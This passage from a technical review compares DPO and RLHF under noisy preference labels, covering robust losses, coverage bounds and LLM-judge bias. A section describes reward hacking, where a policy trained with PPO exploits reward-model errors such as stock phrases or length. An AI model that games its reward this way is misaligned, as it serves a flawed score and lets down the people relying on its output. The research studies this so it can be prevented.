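where L is the DPO loss of each pair and β′ is a new setting. In the gradient, each pair's usual weight is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(−L / β′), so pairs with a high loss count for less. In an example that Wu and colleagues give, one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another, with a flipped label, has a loss of 1.0. With β′ at 0.1, the factors are about 2 and 0.

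Dr. DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst case within a set of plausible data distributions. It gives more weight to low-loss pairs, which already agree with the policy. Wu and colleagues describe this reweighting as a worst case, but an adversary who wanted to make training harder would give more weight to high-loss pairs.

At the default β′ of 1, exp(−L) equals σ(m), the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded ordering. The total weight is then proportional to σ(m) × σ(−m), which is the same at a margin of 3 as at −3. A label that the policy confidently contradicts therefore no longer gets more weight than one it confidently confirms.

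In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive a closely related loss in a different way. They add to the DPO loss a multiple of σ(−m), the probability that the policy assigns to the ordering that contradicts the label. Minimising the average of this term over a dataset is equivalent to minimising the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1. They prove that random label flips at a rate below 50% leave the term's ideal solution unchanged, because that solution is to prefer the majority's choice with certainty.

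This robustness comes from discarding the strength of the preference. A response that 60% of people favour and one that 99% favour both end up with a probability of 100%. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep a small share of the ordinary DPO loss, which they suggest could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

ROPO also removes data, alternating between training and discarding the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To keep the prompts of discarded pairs, it samples new responses from the policy, treats each as worse than the original responses, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. On TL;DR, 60% of the discarded pairs were noisy when Liang and colleagues ranked pairs by the ROPO loss, compared with about 34% when they used the DPO loss.

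They tested the whole procedure with Mistral-7B on the same summarisation data, using GPT-4 to compare the generated summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data and 48.6% after three, while ROPO's win rate rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. DPO's decline is consistent with the policy gradually memorising wrong labels.

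Only part of the advantage comes from the loss. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, DPO had a win rate of 82.7%. The new loss raised it to 86.3% and adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, but adding the new responses lowered it to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component, but in these figures the loss contributed about twice as much. On the original labels, the new loss alone did 1.4 points worse than DPO.

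### Preparing for the worst preference

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, does use a worst case. It needs a soft label q, an estimate of the probability that people prefer y₁. A trainer can get one by averaging several votes, querying an LLM judge repeatedly, or converting the scores of an existing reward model. DPO-PRO then replaces q with the least favourable value within

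q ± √( ρ × q(1 − q) )

and computes the loss for that value. The setting ρ controls the width of the interval. If the policy currently favours y₁, the least favourable value is the lower end.

With ρ at 0.1, a soft label of 95% becomes 88%, and one of 70% becomes 56%. The fitted margin for the 70% pair drops from 0.85 to 0.22. For a soft label of 55%, the interval runs from 39% to 71%, so the policy does best by staying neutral. The method therefore makes the policy cautious where the preference is weak, but it doesn't undo the weakening that flipped labels have already caused. With an ordinary yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the interval has no width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO unless the trainer smooths the labels first.

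Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 pairs. They treated the preferences of a reward model, Eurus 7B, as the truth and added noise by mixing each soft label with its reverse. At a noise level of 0.3, a preference of 90% becomes 66%. At 0.6 it becomes 42%, so most of the weight favours the worse response. The table shows how often the trained models' responses beat the dataset's preferred responses, first as scored by the reward model and then as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The ranges cover three values of ρ.

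| Noise level | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.8 / 43.8 | 29.4 / 44.9 | 27.2–32.6 / 40.3–43.2 |
| 0.3 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 27.0–27.8 / 33.3–35.2 |
| 0.6 | 21.8 / 27.0 | 21.4 / 25.5 | 22.0–24.1 / 28.0–29.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO beats the other methods at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but in their own figures it trails both other methods at 0.3. It leads under both evaluators only at 0.6, where most of the preferences in the data are wrong and any method that learns less from the data should do better.

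A second experiment looks more favourable to DPO-PRO, but its evaluation probably varies too much to rank the methods. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls in a maternal health programme, using 9,500 pairs that an LLM judge had labelled ten times each. At a noise level of 0.3, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO won only 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. Noise should not raise a method's win rate by almost 30 points, as it did here for DPO-PRO. The training data also covers only 190 prompts.

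### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single flip rate ignores the fact that some pairs attract more errors than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability p(x). Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), fits the recorded labels with

−log[ (1 − p(x)) × σ(m) + p(x) × σ(−m) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, allowing for flips. A small logistic model estimates p(x) from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. Training begins with a warm-up phase that fits this flip model, then alternates between it and the policy. A pair has no effect if p(x) is 0.5, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so the policy learns the opposite of the recorded label.

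The table shows the weight each loss gives to one pair, at an assumed flip rate of 20% and the default settings of Dr. DPO and ROPO. The scale differs between methods, so weights are comparable only within a row. The last column shows how many correct labels are needed to balance one wrong label when the policy favours the better response by a margin of 3.

| Loss | Wrong label, m = −3 | Undecided, m = 0 | Correct label, m = 3 | Correct labels per wrong label |
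|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 20 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 | no number is enough |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| ROPO | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| FA-DPO | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 3.4 |

A margin of 3 corresponds to a preference of 95%, and if 20% of labels are flipped, the recorded labels split 3.4 to 1. At this ratio, the updates from correct and wrong labels balance at the true margin under both rDPO and FA-DPO, so both recover it with enough labels per comparison. When the policy fits pairs one by one, a wrong label keeps a large weight under rDPO and continues to change the policy, whereas under FA-DPO its weight fades as the policy more strongly favours the other response.

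Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To simulate labelling errors, they built a logistic model that computed each pair's flip probability from the same kinds of features that FA-DPO can use. They tuned this model so that a chosen share of pairs had a probability above 0.8, then reversed the labels of all those pairs. In these runs they gave FA-DPO only the length features. The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that each model ranked correctly, then its win rate against the model before preference training. DeepSeek-V3 judged the win rates for Pythia, and GPT-4o judged those for the larger models.

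| Model and dataset | Labels reversed | DPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 / 67.0 | 70.1 / 65.6 | 73.1 / 66.9 |
| | 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 61.7 / 54.9 | 69.8 / 66.9 |
| | 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 70.8 / 69.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 0% | 98.9 / 87.0 | 96.8 / 77.3 | 99.6 / 88.7 |
| | 20% | 83.5 / 30.0 | 87.8 / 53.6 | 98.1 / 82.9 |
| | 40% | 58.6 / 26.9 | 56.8 / 54.1 | 98.8 / 78.6 |
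| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 73.9 / 62.9 | 74.0 / 59.8 | 78.8 / 65.1 |
| | 40% | 65.0 / 56.1 | 64.0 / 55.9 | 78.9 / 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 71.4 / 45.8 | 72.0 / 44.8 | 78.1 / 61.4 |
| | 40% | 62.1 / 35.4 | 63.1 / 36.7 | 78.5 / 59.0 |

The gains are large, but the design of the test explains much of them. The features of a pair fully determine whether its label is wrong, so the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, and DPO appears to have learned it. Its accuracy on HH Golden was 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6% as the share of correct labels fell from 90% to 60%, which is roughly what one would see if the policy reproduced the errors on new pairs. FA-DPO stayed near 99% because it could identify the flipped labels and reverse them. Restricting FA-DPO to length hardly made the task harder, since its predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with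 the simulated ones.

Real annotators' errors may be less predictable, and the method cannot easily distinguish an error from an unusual but sincere preference. If people prefer different things in long answers than in short ones, a flip model based on length could treat their choices as errors. The warm-up is important because Xu and colleagues' proof that the flip model converges quickly assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences, which is what training is supposed to achieve. When they skipped the warm-up on HH Golden with 20% of labels reversed, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 85.0% in one configuration.

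Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, learn how much each pair should count instead of using a formula for the flips. They show that suitable weights can cancel any shift that noise causes in the fitted margin. If y₁ is preferred 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, each label for y₁ would have to count 3.2 times as much as a label for y₂. A small neural network computes each pair's weight from the sum and difference of its two implicit rewards.

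Earlier methods of this kind trained the weighting network on a small set of reliable labels. Qu and colleagues replace those labels with a consistency test. They translate prompts from English to Chinese and back, and train the weights so that the policy's preference between two responses stays the same for the original and back-translated prompts. They report gains over several variants of DPO on TL;DR and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, most clearly at medium and high rates of random label flips.

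The proof that the weights recover the clean solution assumes reliable labels, so it doesn't cover the consistency test. A policy can prefer the worse response just as consistently as the better one. The test should detect labels that make the policy erratic, but it is less able to detect a systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers that persists when the prompt is translated.

### The same repairs for a reward model

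Almost none of this is specific to DPO. The cDPO and rDPO corrections depend only on the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse, and a reward model has both. Other researchers had trained reward models with the smoothed loss before rDPO appeared. Dr. DPO, DPO-PRO and the ROPO loss can also be applied to reward models by replacing the implicit margin with the difference between two reward scores. Xu and colleagues give both a reward-model version and a DPO version of their loss.

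A few components need changes before they can be used to train a reward model. ROPO's replacement responses have to come from a policy, since a reward model can't write text. FA-DPO uses the policy's probabilities to estimate how hard a response is to read, so a reward model would need another source for them. The weighting network of Qu and colleagues takes the sum of two implicit rewards as an input. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference data determines only the difference between two scores, so their sum could depend on an arbitrary constant.

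Chowdhury and colleagues also tested these losses in RLHF, by training a reward model on their film-review data with 40% of the labels flipped and then running PPO. The average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased correction, against 0.99 with clean labels. The unbiased correction therefore closed about three quarters of the gap. These losses make DPO usable with noisy labels, but they give little reason to choose it over RLHF, because they help RLHF too.

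### Unknown flip rates and real disagreement

The unbiased correction is exact only if the trainer knows the flip rate, and trainers usually know it only with randomised response, where they set it themselves. Liang and colleagues make this requirement their main objection to rDPO. Suppose again that 90% of honest choices favour y₁ and that flips reduce the recorded share to 74%. The correction estimates the honest share as (0.74 − p̂) / (1 − 2p̂), where p̂ is the assumed flip rate.

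| Assumed flip rate | Corrected preference | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% | no limit |

Assuming too low a rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place, while assuming too high a rate can produce an impossible preference, which makes the loss push the margin up without limit. A cautious trainer would therefore choose a low value. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 10% to 40% on Anthropic's data, where the true rate is unknown, and 10% worked best.

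Such tuning needs held-out pairs, and if their labels contain the same errors, the value that best predicts those labels may not give the best policy. Dr. DPO and ROPO do not need the flip rate but have their own settings. Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ falls as noise increases, and ROPO's filter removes a fixed fifth of the data even if far fewer labels are wrong.

Real disagreement, which is common in datasets such as MultiPref, is harder to handle than any of the simulated flips because there is no correct label to recover. If 60% of readers sincerely prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the right margin is 0.41. A correction for 20% flips raises the 60% preference to 67%, and Dr. DPO at its default setting raises it towards 100%. DPO-PRO, with ρ at 0.1, reduces it to an even split. Each loss distorts a preference that was recorded accurately, in a direction that depends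 on what the trainer assumed about errors.

The best available evidence on how the repairs handle naturally occurring noise comes from tests without added flips, and these results are much less impressive. On the original labels, Xu and colleagues found that FA-DPO improved Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback by 4.8 points but left its win rate unchanged. Each win rate is based on about 1,000 comparisons, so differences of one or two points could easily be chance. Chowdhury and colleagues reported that rDPO clearly outperformed DPO on Anthropic's data with Llama-2-7B. On the same dataset with Pythia-2.8B, Wu and colleagues measured a win rate of 52.2% for rDPO and 54.4% for DPO. Liang and colleagues compared the two methods on three datasets with two models each, and rDPO did worse than DPO in all six cases.

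Even when labels are flipped artificially, the repaired losses do best in experiments by the people who proposed them. With 40% of labels flipped at random, rDPO matched training on clean labels in its original test, but Liang and colleagues found that it beat DPO by 0.5 to 11 points, and by at most 3 points with Mistral-7B. At the same flip rate, Dr. DPO raised the win rate from 49.0% to 61.7% in tests by Wu and colleagues. That is 5 points higher than Dr. DPO achieved on the original labels, although its accuracy in ranking pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. A policy can evidently rank new pairs less accurately and still write responses that a judge prefers, so ranking accuracy is an unreliable substitute for testing the model's responses.

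## The case that a separate reward model protects the policy

Loss functions that correct for bad labels help both DPO and reward models, so they don't settle which method copes better. Supporters of RLHF argue that its two stages also protect the policy. The reward model combines information from many labels before any of it reaches the policy, and developers can test the model on held-out pairs and discard it if it does badly. The policy then learns from scores for responses it generates during training, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) calls online learning, so a mislabelled pair never directly raises the probability of a bad response.

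Averaging over many pairs gives RLHF no advantage over DPO, because DPO also fits one set of parameters to all the pairs. In the regression analysis, both methods end up with the same shrunken margins. Testing the reward model on held-out pairs is more useful, but the held-out labels usually contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. If 20% of them are random flips, a reward model that ranks 85% of pairs correctly will agree with only 71% of the labels, and a perfect one with 80%. A developer who knows the flip rate can allow for that. But if annotators favour long answers throughout the dataset, a reward model that has learned this bias will score higher on the test than one that hasn't. Developers can run the same test on DPO's implicit rewards, but only after training the policy.

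The scoring of fresh responses is a more substantial difference, because it affects what happens to responses that the dataset doesn't contain.

### A response that annotators never see

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy writes y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never writes y₃, a summary containing made-up facts, so annotators never compare y₃ with anything. People prefer y₁ to y₂ by a margin of 1, and β is 0.5. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, and is lowest when this ratio is e², or about 7.4. A policy that writes y₁ 88% of the time and y₂ 12% of the time therefore has the same DPO loss as one that writes y₁ 8.8% of the time, y₂ 1.2% and y₃ 90%, because the ratio is about 7.3 in both cases.

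RLHF can distinguish these two policies because its KL penalty applies to the texts the policy generates. The second policy produces y₃ in nine samples out of ten. Since the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite and no finite reward can offset it.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this can happen even when DPO has learned the rewards of y₁ and y₂ almost exactly. Their proof assumes that DPO has also learned the absolute level of these rewards, which comparisons can't reveal. Even then, if both implicit rewards are 0.05 too low and β is 0.1, the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ add up to e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and the other 39% can go to y₃. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) had already given an example in which DPO produces a response that RLHF never would. According to Song and colleagues, that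 example allows DPO's reward errors to be arbitrarily large, while theirs works with small ones.

These proofs show that a bad policy can fit the data as well as a good one, but not that training will find the bad one. DPO starts from the reference policy, and a language model's responses share parameters, so training on y₁ and y₂ also changes y₃, which can help or hurt. In another three-response example, Song and colleagues give y₁ the features (1, 0), y₂ the features (½, ½) and y₃ the features (0, 1). Suppose the reference policy writes each response a third of the time, the dataset compares only y₁ with y₂, and people prefer y₂ by a margin of 1. With β at 0.5, the log-linear policy that fits this preference writes y₁ 1.6% of the time, y₂ 11.7% and y₃ 86.7%.

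Both responses in the data have become less likely, as researchers often observe in DPO training. The result is correct if y₃ is the best of the three. If wrong labels produced the apparent preference for y₂, the policy has extended the mistake to y₃, which nobody judged. A reward model with the same features would extend it in the same way, and the KL penalty would not prevent this, because the reference policy already generates y₃ quite often.

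### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), which shows how much more often a policy writes a response than the reference policy does. Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant C for every prompt, every response and every policy that training could select. Under this condition, they prove that

DPO's shortfall ≤ (a constant) × C × √(mean squared error of the implicit rewards)

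where the error is an average over responses from the reference policy. Without global coverage, they show that DPO has no guarantee at all. The bound for RLHF has the same form, but C only has to hold for policies within a KL divergence of 2R/β from the reference policy, where R limits the size of the reward model's scores.

Global coverage is a very demanding condition for text. If each token of a 50-token summary has a 10% probability under the reference policy, the whole summary has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. C must therefore be at least 10⁵⁰ if training could select a policy that always writes this summary.

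The condition for RLHF is weaker, but it can still leave C very large. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, the ideal RLHF policy may make a response up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the reference policy does. Song and colleagues note that a limit on the KL divergence allows exponentially large ratios. They also concede that RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score, but they consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no natural equivalent to clipping or normalisation, since its implicit reward is the logarithm of a probability ratio.

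In the regression analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the error bounds for RLHF and DPO both depend on coverage through a factor √κ. κ compares the feature differences that a policy's responses produce with those in the data, in the direction the data covers worst. The RLHF bound uses κ only for the policy that the trained policy is compared with, normally the best one, while the DPO bound uses the largest κ of any policy in the class.

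In the toy example with accuracy and length as features, suppose the summaries in the data vary much more in accuracy than in length, with mean squared differences of 0.25 and 0.0025. If the best policy's summaries differ by the same amounts, its κ is 1. If the class also contains a policy whose summaries have a mean squared difference in length of 0.25, that policy's κ is 100. DPO's coverage factor is then 10, while RLHF's is 1. The factor multiplies the noise terms, so the same flipped labels could add ten times as much to DPO's loss. However, a larger upper limit on the loss doesn't prove that the loss is larger, and Zhou and colleagues rely on counterexamples by Song and colleagues for their claim that DPO needs the stronger condition.

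### Pessimism, which PPO lacks

The favourable RLHF bound applies to a version of the algorithm that few developers could run. This version uses an approach theorists call pessimism, which keeps every set of reward weights that is plausible given the data instead of a single estimate. The algorithm scores each policy using the weights that make that policy look worst relative to the reference policy, then selects the policy with the highest score.

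Suppose the estimated reward is 1 ± 0.2 for y₁, which resembles many responses in the data, and 3 ± 4 for y₃, which resembles hardly any. The pessimistic algorithm compares their worst cases, 0.8 and −1, and favours y₁. PPO as developers normally run it uses only the estimates of 1 and 3, so it favours y₃. Label noise widens the ranges. At a flip rate of 20%, correcting for the flips multiplies the random error by 1.67, which turns 3 ± 4 into about 3 ± 6.7. The pessimistic algorithm then penalises y₃ more heavily, but PPO still gives it the same reward of 3.

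Without pessimism, the algorithm that Zhou and colleagues analyse maximises the estimated reward, and their guarantee then requires data that varies in every direction. Song and colleagues describe the earlier pessimistic algorithm that such results build on as computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models. They suspect that ordinary RLHF cannot get a useful guarantee from coverage of a single policy, because the KL penalty is too weak a substitute for pessimism. In theory, RLHF with a KL penalty therefore needs less coverage than DPO but more than Zhou and colleagues' bound implies.

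The penalty also does not depend on a reward model. Song and colleagues add it to DPO in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which samples new responses from the policy to estimate its KL divergence but never scores or labels them. They trained two Pythia models on the TL;DR summaries, with three runs of each method, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
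|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy and wrote better summaries. Its win rates are still below those that an earlier study reported for PPO, so the penalty may explain only part of PPO's advantage. These runs used the original labels, and it is unknown whether HyPO also limits the damage from flipped labels.

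### When training finds the reward model's mistakes

Critics of RLHF reply that reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, including those that the reward model overrates. As training continues, the score may rise while the true quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues list it among the main difficulties of the reinforcement learning stage.

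Selection alone is enough to produce overestimates. Suppose 100 summaries are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. On average, the summary with the highest score will be overrated by about 1.25.

The KL penalty limits the damage only while the errors are small relative to β. In a variant of the earlier example with the invented summary, the reference policy writes y₃ once in a thousand samples and divides the rest equally between y₁ and y₂. The reward model correctly gives y₁ a score of 1 and y₂ a score of 0. The table shows how often the ideal RLHF policy writes y₃.

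| Score for y₃ | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 9% | 85% |
| 5 | 84% | more than 99.9% |

DPO's loss does not depend on the probability of a response that is missing from the preference data, whereas PPO trains the policy to produce such a response if the reward model scores it too highly. Whether a separate reward model helps therefore depends on how it scores unfamiliar responses.

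Wrong labels can make those scores worse even if they are random. Flips mostly shrink the margin when many pairs concern the same feature, but when only a few do, the wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose that only five pairs show whether people like a particular feature, that honest annotators would all agree, and that the flip rate is 20%. The chance that at least three of the five labels are wrong is about 5.8%, so the reward model would learn roughly 58 of 1,000 such features the wrong way round. PPO can exploit any of these that the policy is able to produce. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If annotators reward length regardless of content, PPO can train the policy to write answers longer than any the annotators have seen.

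In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a reward that was consistently wrong. They used PPO, without a KL penalty, to train the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems. Regardless of the answer, each appearance of one of 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to", added 0.025 to the reward, up to a total of 1. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 5% to a peak of 70.2%, presumably because these phrases tend to accompany useful reasoning. It then fell because the model began to reconsider its solutions so many times that it reached the length limit before giving an answer. A penalty for repeated text didn't prevent this, since the model approached the problem from a different viewpoint each time.

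DPO can over-optimise too. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, DPO drifted further from the reference policy than HyPO did. In their financial-advice experiment, Zhou and colleagues got better results by flipping about 27% of the labels and training with the corrected loss than by using ordinary DPO on the intact labels. They suspect that the added noise reduces over-optimisation.

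### Both methods on the same labels

Few experiments train both methods on the same corrupted labels. The most direct comparison is the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, with 40% of the labels flipped, and its results don't favour the reward model. The table shows the average reward for each method.

| Labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, ordinary loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
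| Flipped labels, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Flipped labels, unbiased loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With the ordinary loss, the flips hurt RLHF about twice as much as they hurt DPO. The standard deviations, 0.41 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO, are what one would expect if almost every review scored close to 0 or 1, so roughly 22% of the RLHF policy's reviews were negative, compared with 12% of DPO's.

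The ranking could have been different if training had stopped earlier. DPO's average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, but Chowdhury and colleagues report PPO's reward only at the end of training. The task also leaves little room for RLHF's theoretical advantage, because the reference policy generated the training pairs, so they cover its usual responses well, and the only aim is a positive tone. The result contradicts the claim that a reward model always protects the policy, but it comes from one small model at one flip rate.

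*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compares a collaborative reward modelling method with DPO, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. The comparison is a useful test of complete methods but is less informative about the effect of a separate reward model, because the collaborative method also uses a special training procedure.

Most other comparisons use whatever noise the data already contains. The best-known is *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which tested both methods on safety data that also marks each response as safe or unsafe. DPO did poorly when its starting model had been trained on text that differed from the preference data. Its safety rate rose considerably after the researchers removed pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses, although removing the pairs with two safe responses made the model much less helpful. An iterative form of DPO, in which the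 policy generates new responses and a learned reward model labels them, reached a safety rate comparable to PPO's.

The iterative result suggests that fresh responses and a reward model help, but that PPO itself is not essential. It is weaker evidence about label noise, because filtering removed pairs with doubtful labels but also changed which kinds of response the policy learned from. Either change could have caused the improvement.

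*Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO learns poorly from difficult pairs, where the two responses are close in quality. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO achieved a reward of 1.907 after training on 20,000 easy pairs and 1.859 after training on all 80,000, whereas PPO did best with the full set. Difficult pairs have the least stable labels, so these results fit the view that unreliable pairs harm DPO more. But PPO uses only the prompts from the data at this stage, so the experiment can't show how it would respond to a reward model trained on worse labels.

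Newer tests with flipped labels show that DPO can work well without a separate reward model, at least when the errors are random. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, three times at each flip rate. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, its modified DPO won 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of comparisons with ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels. More noise should not improve a policy, so the slight rise is probably chance. The test compared versions of DPO, so it doesn't show how RLHF would have done on the same labels.

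The unflipped labels in such tests may also be wrong. In experiments for *PLC-DPO* (2026), which estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, an independent reward model disagreed with the original label on 22.9% of 8,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs. If the label was wrong in every such case, flipping 20% of all labels at random would leave about 34% wrong. If the reward model was wrong in many of these cases, it would protect a policy poorly.

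### Reinforcement learning with reversed rewards

Research on mathematical reasoning seems to offer RLHF stronger support. In their main experiment, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 problems. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 if it didn't. For a random share of the problems, the program reversed the rewards of all four sampled responses. When 40% of problems had reversed rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for true rewards, but training collapsed at 50%.

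The average reward explains both results. At a reversal rate of 40%, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. This gap is a fifth of its normal size but still favours correct answers, and it disappears at a rate of 50%. Because the reversals are independent, their effects on the policy largely cancel over many questions. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing rewards separately for each response does even less harm, since other responses to the same question still receive the right reward.

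The policy also had little opportunity to memorise the errors. The published training curves cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, so training could have used at most about 19,200 of the 57,000 problems and had no need to repeat any. DPO often makes several passes through the same pairs, and the extra passes lowered its win rate in tests by Liang and colleagues.

Errors in a reward model's training labels don't cancel in the same way, because the model's scores are fixed by the time PPO begins. Suppose mislabelled pairs cause it to score responses with invented facts one point too high. Over 1,000 such responses, the error adds up to 1,000 points. If each response instead received a random error of plus or minus one, the total would typically be only about 32 points from zero. Further training averages out random errors like these, but it keeps rewarding the policy for inventing facts.

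In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues study when an unreliable checker only slows reinforcement learning and when it reverses it. They model training as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning. A checker that is accurate on average may still favour a wrong one. For example, a checker might accept 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, except for one kind of mistake that it always accepts. Solutions with that mistake earn an average reward of 1, while correct ones earn 0.9, so training favours the mistake. Reward models trained on biased labels are likely to have similar weaknesses.

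The tolerance that Lv and colleagues found also depends on the model. Qwen-2.5-3B was about as robust as the 7B version, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse even with true rewards and tolerated reversed ones poorly. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly brings out reasoning that Qwen had already learned in pretraining. The phrase reward supports this, since it raised accuracy to 70% without checking any answers. When models are trained on preferences about tone or values, they may have no similar pretrained ability to bring out.

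Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that truly noisy data makes reasoning substantially worse, disputing the wider belief that reinforcement learning withstands bad data. They argue that studies claiming models can learn to reason from data in which every answer is wrong relied on contaminated datasets. This criticism applies less to the experiment with reversed rewards, where the researchers set the error rate themselves, but it is a reason not to extend that result to other kinds of error.

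In a further experiment, closer to ordinary RLHF, Lv and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of answers to open-ended questions, and ran PPO with versions that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate on held-out data. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy from the 85% reward model beat the one from the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, which is only eight questions, but it was clearly better than the one from the 65% model. Policies can evidently tolerate some loss of accuracy in the reward model. However, the less accurate versions were less accurate because they had had less training, so they may make different mistakes from a reward model that has learned from wrong labels.

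Training of the smaller Qwen model, Qwen-2.5-3B, collapsed on these open-ended questions when an ordinary reward model supplied the scores, even though the model had withstood randomly reversed rewards in mathematics.

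## Synthetic preference data under each method

Synthetic preference pairs can cause problems in both RLHF and DPO. The labels may reflect the biases of an LLM judge, and the responses may come from a model that writes quite differently from the policy.

The two problems need different remedies. Kim and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the responses shrinks as a dataset grows, and matters even less when developers keep replacing old responses with new ones from the policy. A judge's errors, however, persist at any dataset size. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that sway LLM judges: length, formatting, and the response's resemblance to the judge's own writing.

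### A judge that favours long answers

In the earlier example of two Reddit summaries described by accuracy and length, people give accuracy a weight of 2 and length a weight of −2, so they prefer y₁, the shorter and more accurate summary, by a margin of 2.2. Suppose an LLM judge also gives accuracy a weight of 2 but gives length a weight of +1. Its margin is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.7, so it picks y₁ 67% of the time, compared with 90% for people.

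On this pair alone, the judge has the same effect as a random flip rate of 29%. But a loss that corrects for random flips would increase the error on other pairs. If two summaries are equally accurate and their lengths differ by 0.5, people prefer the shorter one 73% of the time, while the judge prefers the longer one 62% of the time. Correcting for a flip rate of 29% would raise the preference for the longer summary from 62% to 79%.

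With enough labels, an RLHF reward model learns the judge's weights of 2 and 1, and so does DPO's implicit reward in the log-linear setting. The damage is greatest when the policy can generate a summary longer than any in the data, such as y₃, which is padded and inaccurate.

| Summary | Accuracy | Length | Reward by people's weights | Reward by the judge's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
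| y₂ | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| y₃ | 0.2 | 2.0 | −3.6 | 2.4 |

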